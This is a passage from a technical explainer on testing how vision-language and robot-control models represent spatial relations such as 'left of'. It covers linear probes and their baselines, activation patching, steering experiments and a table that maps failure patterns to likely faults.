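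One reason is that information moves between words and image patches before the output stage uses it. In π0.5, image patches can attend to the command, so attention to a patch may carry information from the command. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, information also moves from image patches to words. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the model's answers about spatial relations depend mainly on information stored at the words of the question (98% on synthetic pictures and 91% on natural ones). A map of attention from the answer to the picture would miss most of that information.

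### Linear probes for relative position

A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. If **h** is the list of numbers at some layer, the probe computes **w** · **h** + *b* and predicts yes when the result is above zero. To probe for "left of", the tester labels each scene using the formula (**t** − **r**) · **l** > 0 from the section on frames, fits **w** and *b* on some scenes, and measures the probe's accuracy on other scenes.

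In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) probed OpenVLA on LIBERO's Spatial suite for left, right, front and behind, along with other states. The probes exceeded 90% accuracy at most of the 33 layers. But the researchers note that a probe could do well by recognizing the task, because only the two black bowls changed position between tasks. Some labels also hardly varied. The researchers kept any relation that held in at least 1% of the frames, and for one that holds in 2%, a probe that always predicts "false" is 98% accurate.

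A probe's score needs to be compared with baselines, such as always giving the most common answer. The tester can also train the same probe on the raw input, to see how well it can identify the relation without the network's help. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a comparison for this purpose in its study of an agent that plays the grid puzzle Sokoban. The most useful probe test for new combinations is to train the probe on some pairs of objects and test it on others. If the probe is still accurate, the network represents "left of" in a similar way for both sets of pairs.

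Even then, the agent may not use what the probe finds. Liao and colleagues compared probe accuracy with the model's own answers, and repeated the questions with a blank grey picture:

| Direction | Probe accuracy | Model's accuracy, real picture | Model's accuracy, grey picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left / right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above / below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| Front / back | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

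The probe did best on above and below, where the model scored the same without seeing the picture. The model mostly answered "above" whatever the picture showed. Strengthening the internal signal for this direction raised accuracy to 79%, but the gain was nearly as large with the grey picture (19 points against 21), so it is little evidence of hidden spatial knowledge. Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe had picked up the model's preference for "above". A constant preference can't fully explain the probe's success, because it doesn't distinguish one item from another. The probe must also have used something specific to each question, perhaps the names of the objects. For front and back, the model used the picture, but in the wrong direction.

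Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap in robots. Probes recovered the newly named object almost perfectly, but four policies went for the old one in 86.5% to 98.3% of simulated trials. The probes used activity at the words of the command, which included the object's name, so their high accuracy was to be expected.

### Changing the signal and watching the action

The tester has to change a signal to find out whether the agent uses it. In activation patching, the tester runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies part of the internal activity from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's output changes to match the first's. A simpler variant removes the direction a probe has found, as *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes for probes that predict a robot's movements.

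Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, isolated a location signal in 11 vision-language models. They showed each object at 16 places, recorded the activity at the word for the object, and subtracted that object's average over all places. Averaging the remainders over many objects left a signal for each place that didn't depend on the object. Using these signals to shift objects the wrong way flipped a median of 64.6% of the models' left-right answers, while random changes of the same size flipped 29.5%. The difference is good evidence that the models use the signal, but the random control is essential because random changes also flip many answers.

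A probe can also find information in a place the model doesn't mainly rely on. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used a probe to read an object's position almost perfectly from the image patches that covered it. Swapping those patches between the left and right objects didn't reliably change the model's answer, but swapping whole vertical strips, including the background, did. Amplifying the position signal across the entire image corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's mistakes on photographs, while amplifying random directions corrected 13.1%.

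When a question has only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes the answer seems to have the intended effect. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) left the picture unchanged and mirrored only the code that marks each patch's column for the vision network. In three models, 84.3% to 93.2% of left-right answers then matched those for a truly mirrored picture. But scrambling the columns at random also flipped many answers. It is more telling that scrambles that reversed the order of the two objects flipped answers 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points more often than scrambles that kept it.

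The tester also has to check the final output. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, added a location signal to Janus-Pro-7B and looked at which answer letter the model favoured next. The model switched to the intended letter 40 percentage points more often than after a random change, but the same kind of intervention did not change accuracy when the model wrote out its answer in full.

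For a robot, the final output is a movement. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* describes patching experiments on π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, with two objects such as an apple on the left and a banana on the right. The effect of a patch is

*E* = (τ_patched − τ_original) · (τ_other − τ_original) / |τ_other − τ_original|²,

where each τ is a predicted path of the arm and τ_other is the path toward the other object. *E* is 0 if the patch has no effect in that direction and 1 if the arm is fully redirected. Three kinds of paired run separate what the copied activity may contain:

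| Copied information | Other object named and objects swapped | Other object named, same scene | Same command, objects swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the scene | redirects | no effect | redirects |
| Which object to take | redirects | redirects | no effect |
| Where to reach | no effect | redirects | redirects |

For the first kind of pair, patching the connections that feed the action network moved the arm by at most 0.022. For the other two kinds, patching three neighbouring connections gave an average *E* of around 0.7 in MolmoBot and π0.5 and over 0.4 in MolmoAct2. This matches the last row, so the models have already computed a place to reach by this stage. Earlier in the network, activity at the object's name determined which object the arm reached for. The experiments cover only the first moment of each run, 13 pairs of objects and two positions.

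Their commands named the object directly, but the method extends to relation words. In the eight-object grid, "the blue square north of a red circle" is A and "south of a red circle" is D. The tester sets up a second scene in which the blue square south of a red circle is in A's position. The tester then copies the activity at "south of" from a run in the second scene into a run in the first scene whose command says "north of". If the copied activity represents the relation, the agent should go to D. If it represents a place, the agent should still go to A. The tester can also copy the activity from a run with a familiar pair of objects into a run with a held-out pair. If the agent follows the copied relation there too, it handles both pairs with the same internal activity.

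### From failure pattern to likely fault

Kang and colleagues suggest an order for such a search. They first checked whether the internal location signals were wrong on the questions a model failed. In LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 they often were, which suggests that the fault arose before the later language stage. They then blurred either the object or other parts of the picture. LLaVA tended to fail when it was unusually sensitive to blurring the other parts, which suggests that its vision network hadn't found the object. Llama's failures showed no such link, so its fault was probably in the transfer from picture to words.

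Behavioural tests take less effort and should come first. The table lists the most likely fault for each pattern, but an agent can have several faults at once. For example, reversing a relation and using an unexpected frame of reference can each make the agent choose the same wrong object every time.

| Failure pattern | Likely fault | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with "the bottle is right of the box" but not with "the box is left of the bottle" | Parsing | Ask the language component for the target, reference object and relation, without a picture |
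| Moves the reference object instead of the target | Parsing | Swap the two nouns and see whether the choice changes |
| Fails even when the command names a unique object | Perception, or action if it heads for the right one | Supply the true positions of the objects |
| Scores the same with a blank picture | Perception: the agent isn't using the image | Compare the relations one by one |
| Chooses evenly among lookalikes | Relation | Remove the relation word; the choices should stay the same |
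| Gives the same relation whichever of the two objects the question is about | Relation | Test whether it can locate each object alone |
| Goes to where the target stood in training | Relation: a memorized place | Move the objects and keep the command |
| Handles familiar pairs but guesses on held-out ones | Relation: learned only for some objects | Increase the number of partners in training, or patch in the signal from a familiar pair |
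| Picks the same wrong candidate nearly every time | Frame, or a reversed relation | Turn the chair, then move the speaker and the agent |
| Heads for the right object but misses or drops it | Action | Repeat with a command that has no relation |
| Reaches the goal and then undoes it | Action: the agent doesn't stop | Compare success at any time with success at the end |
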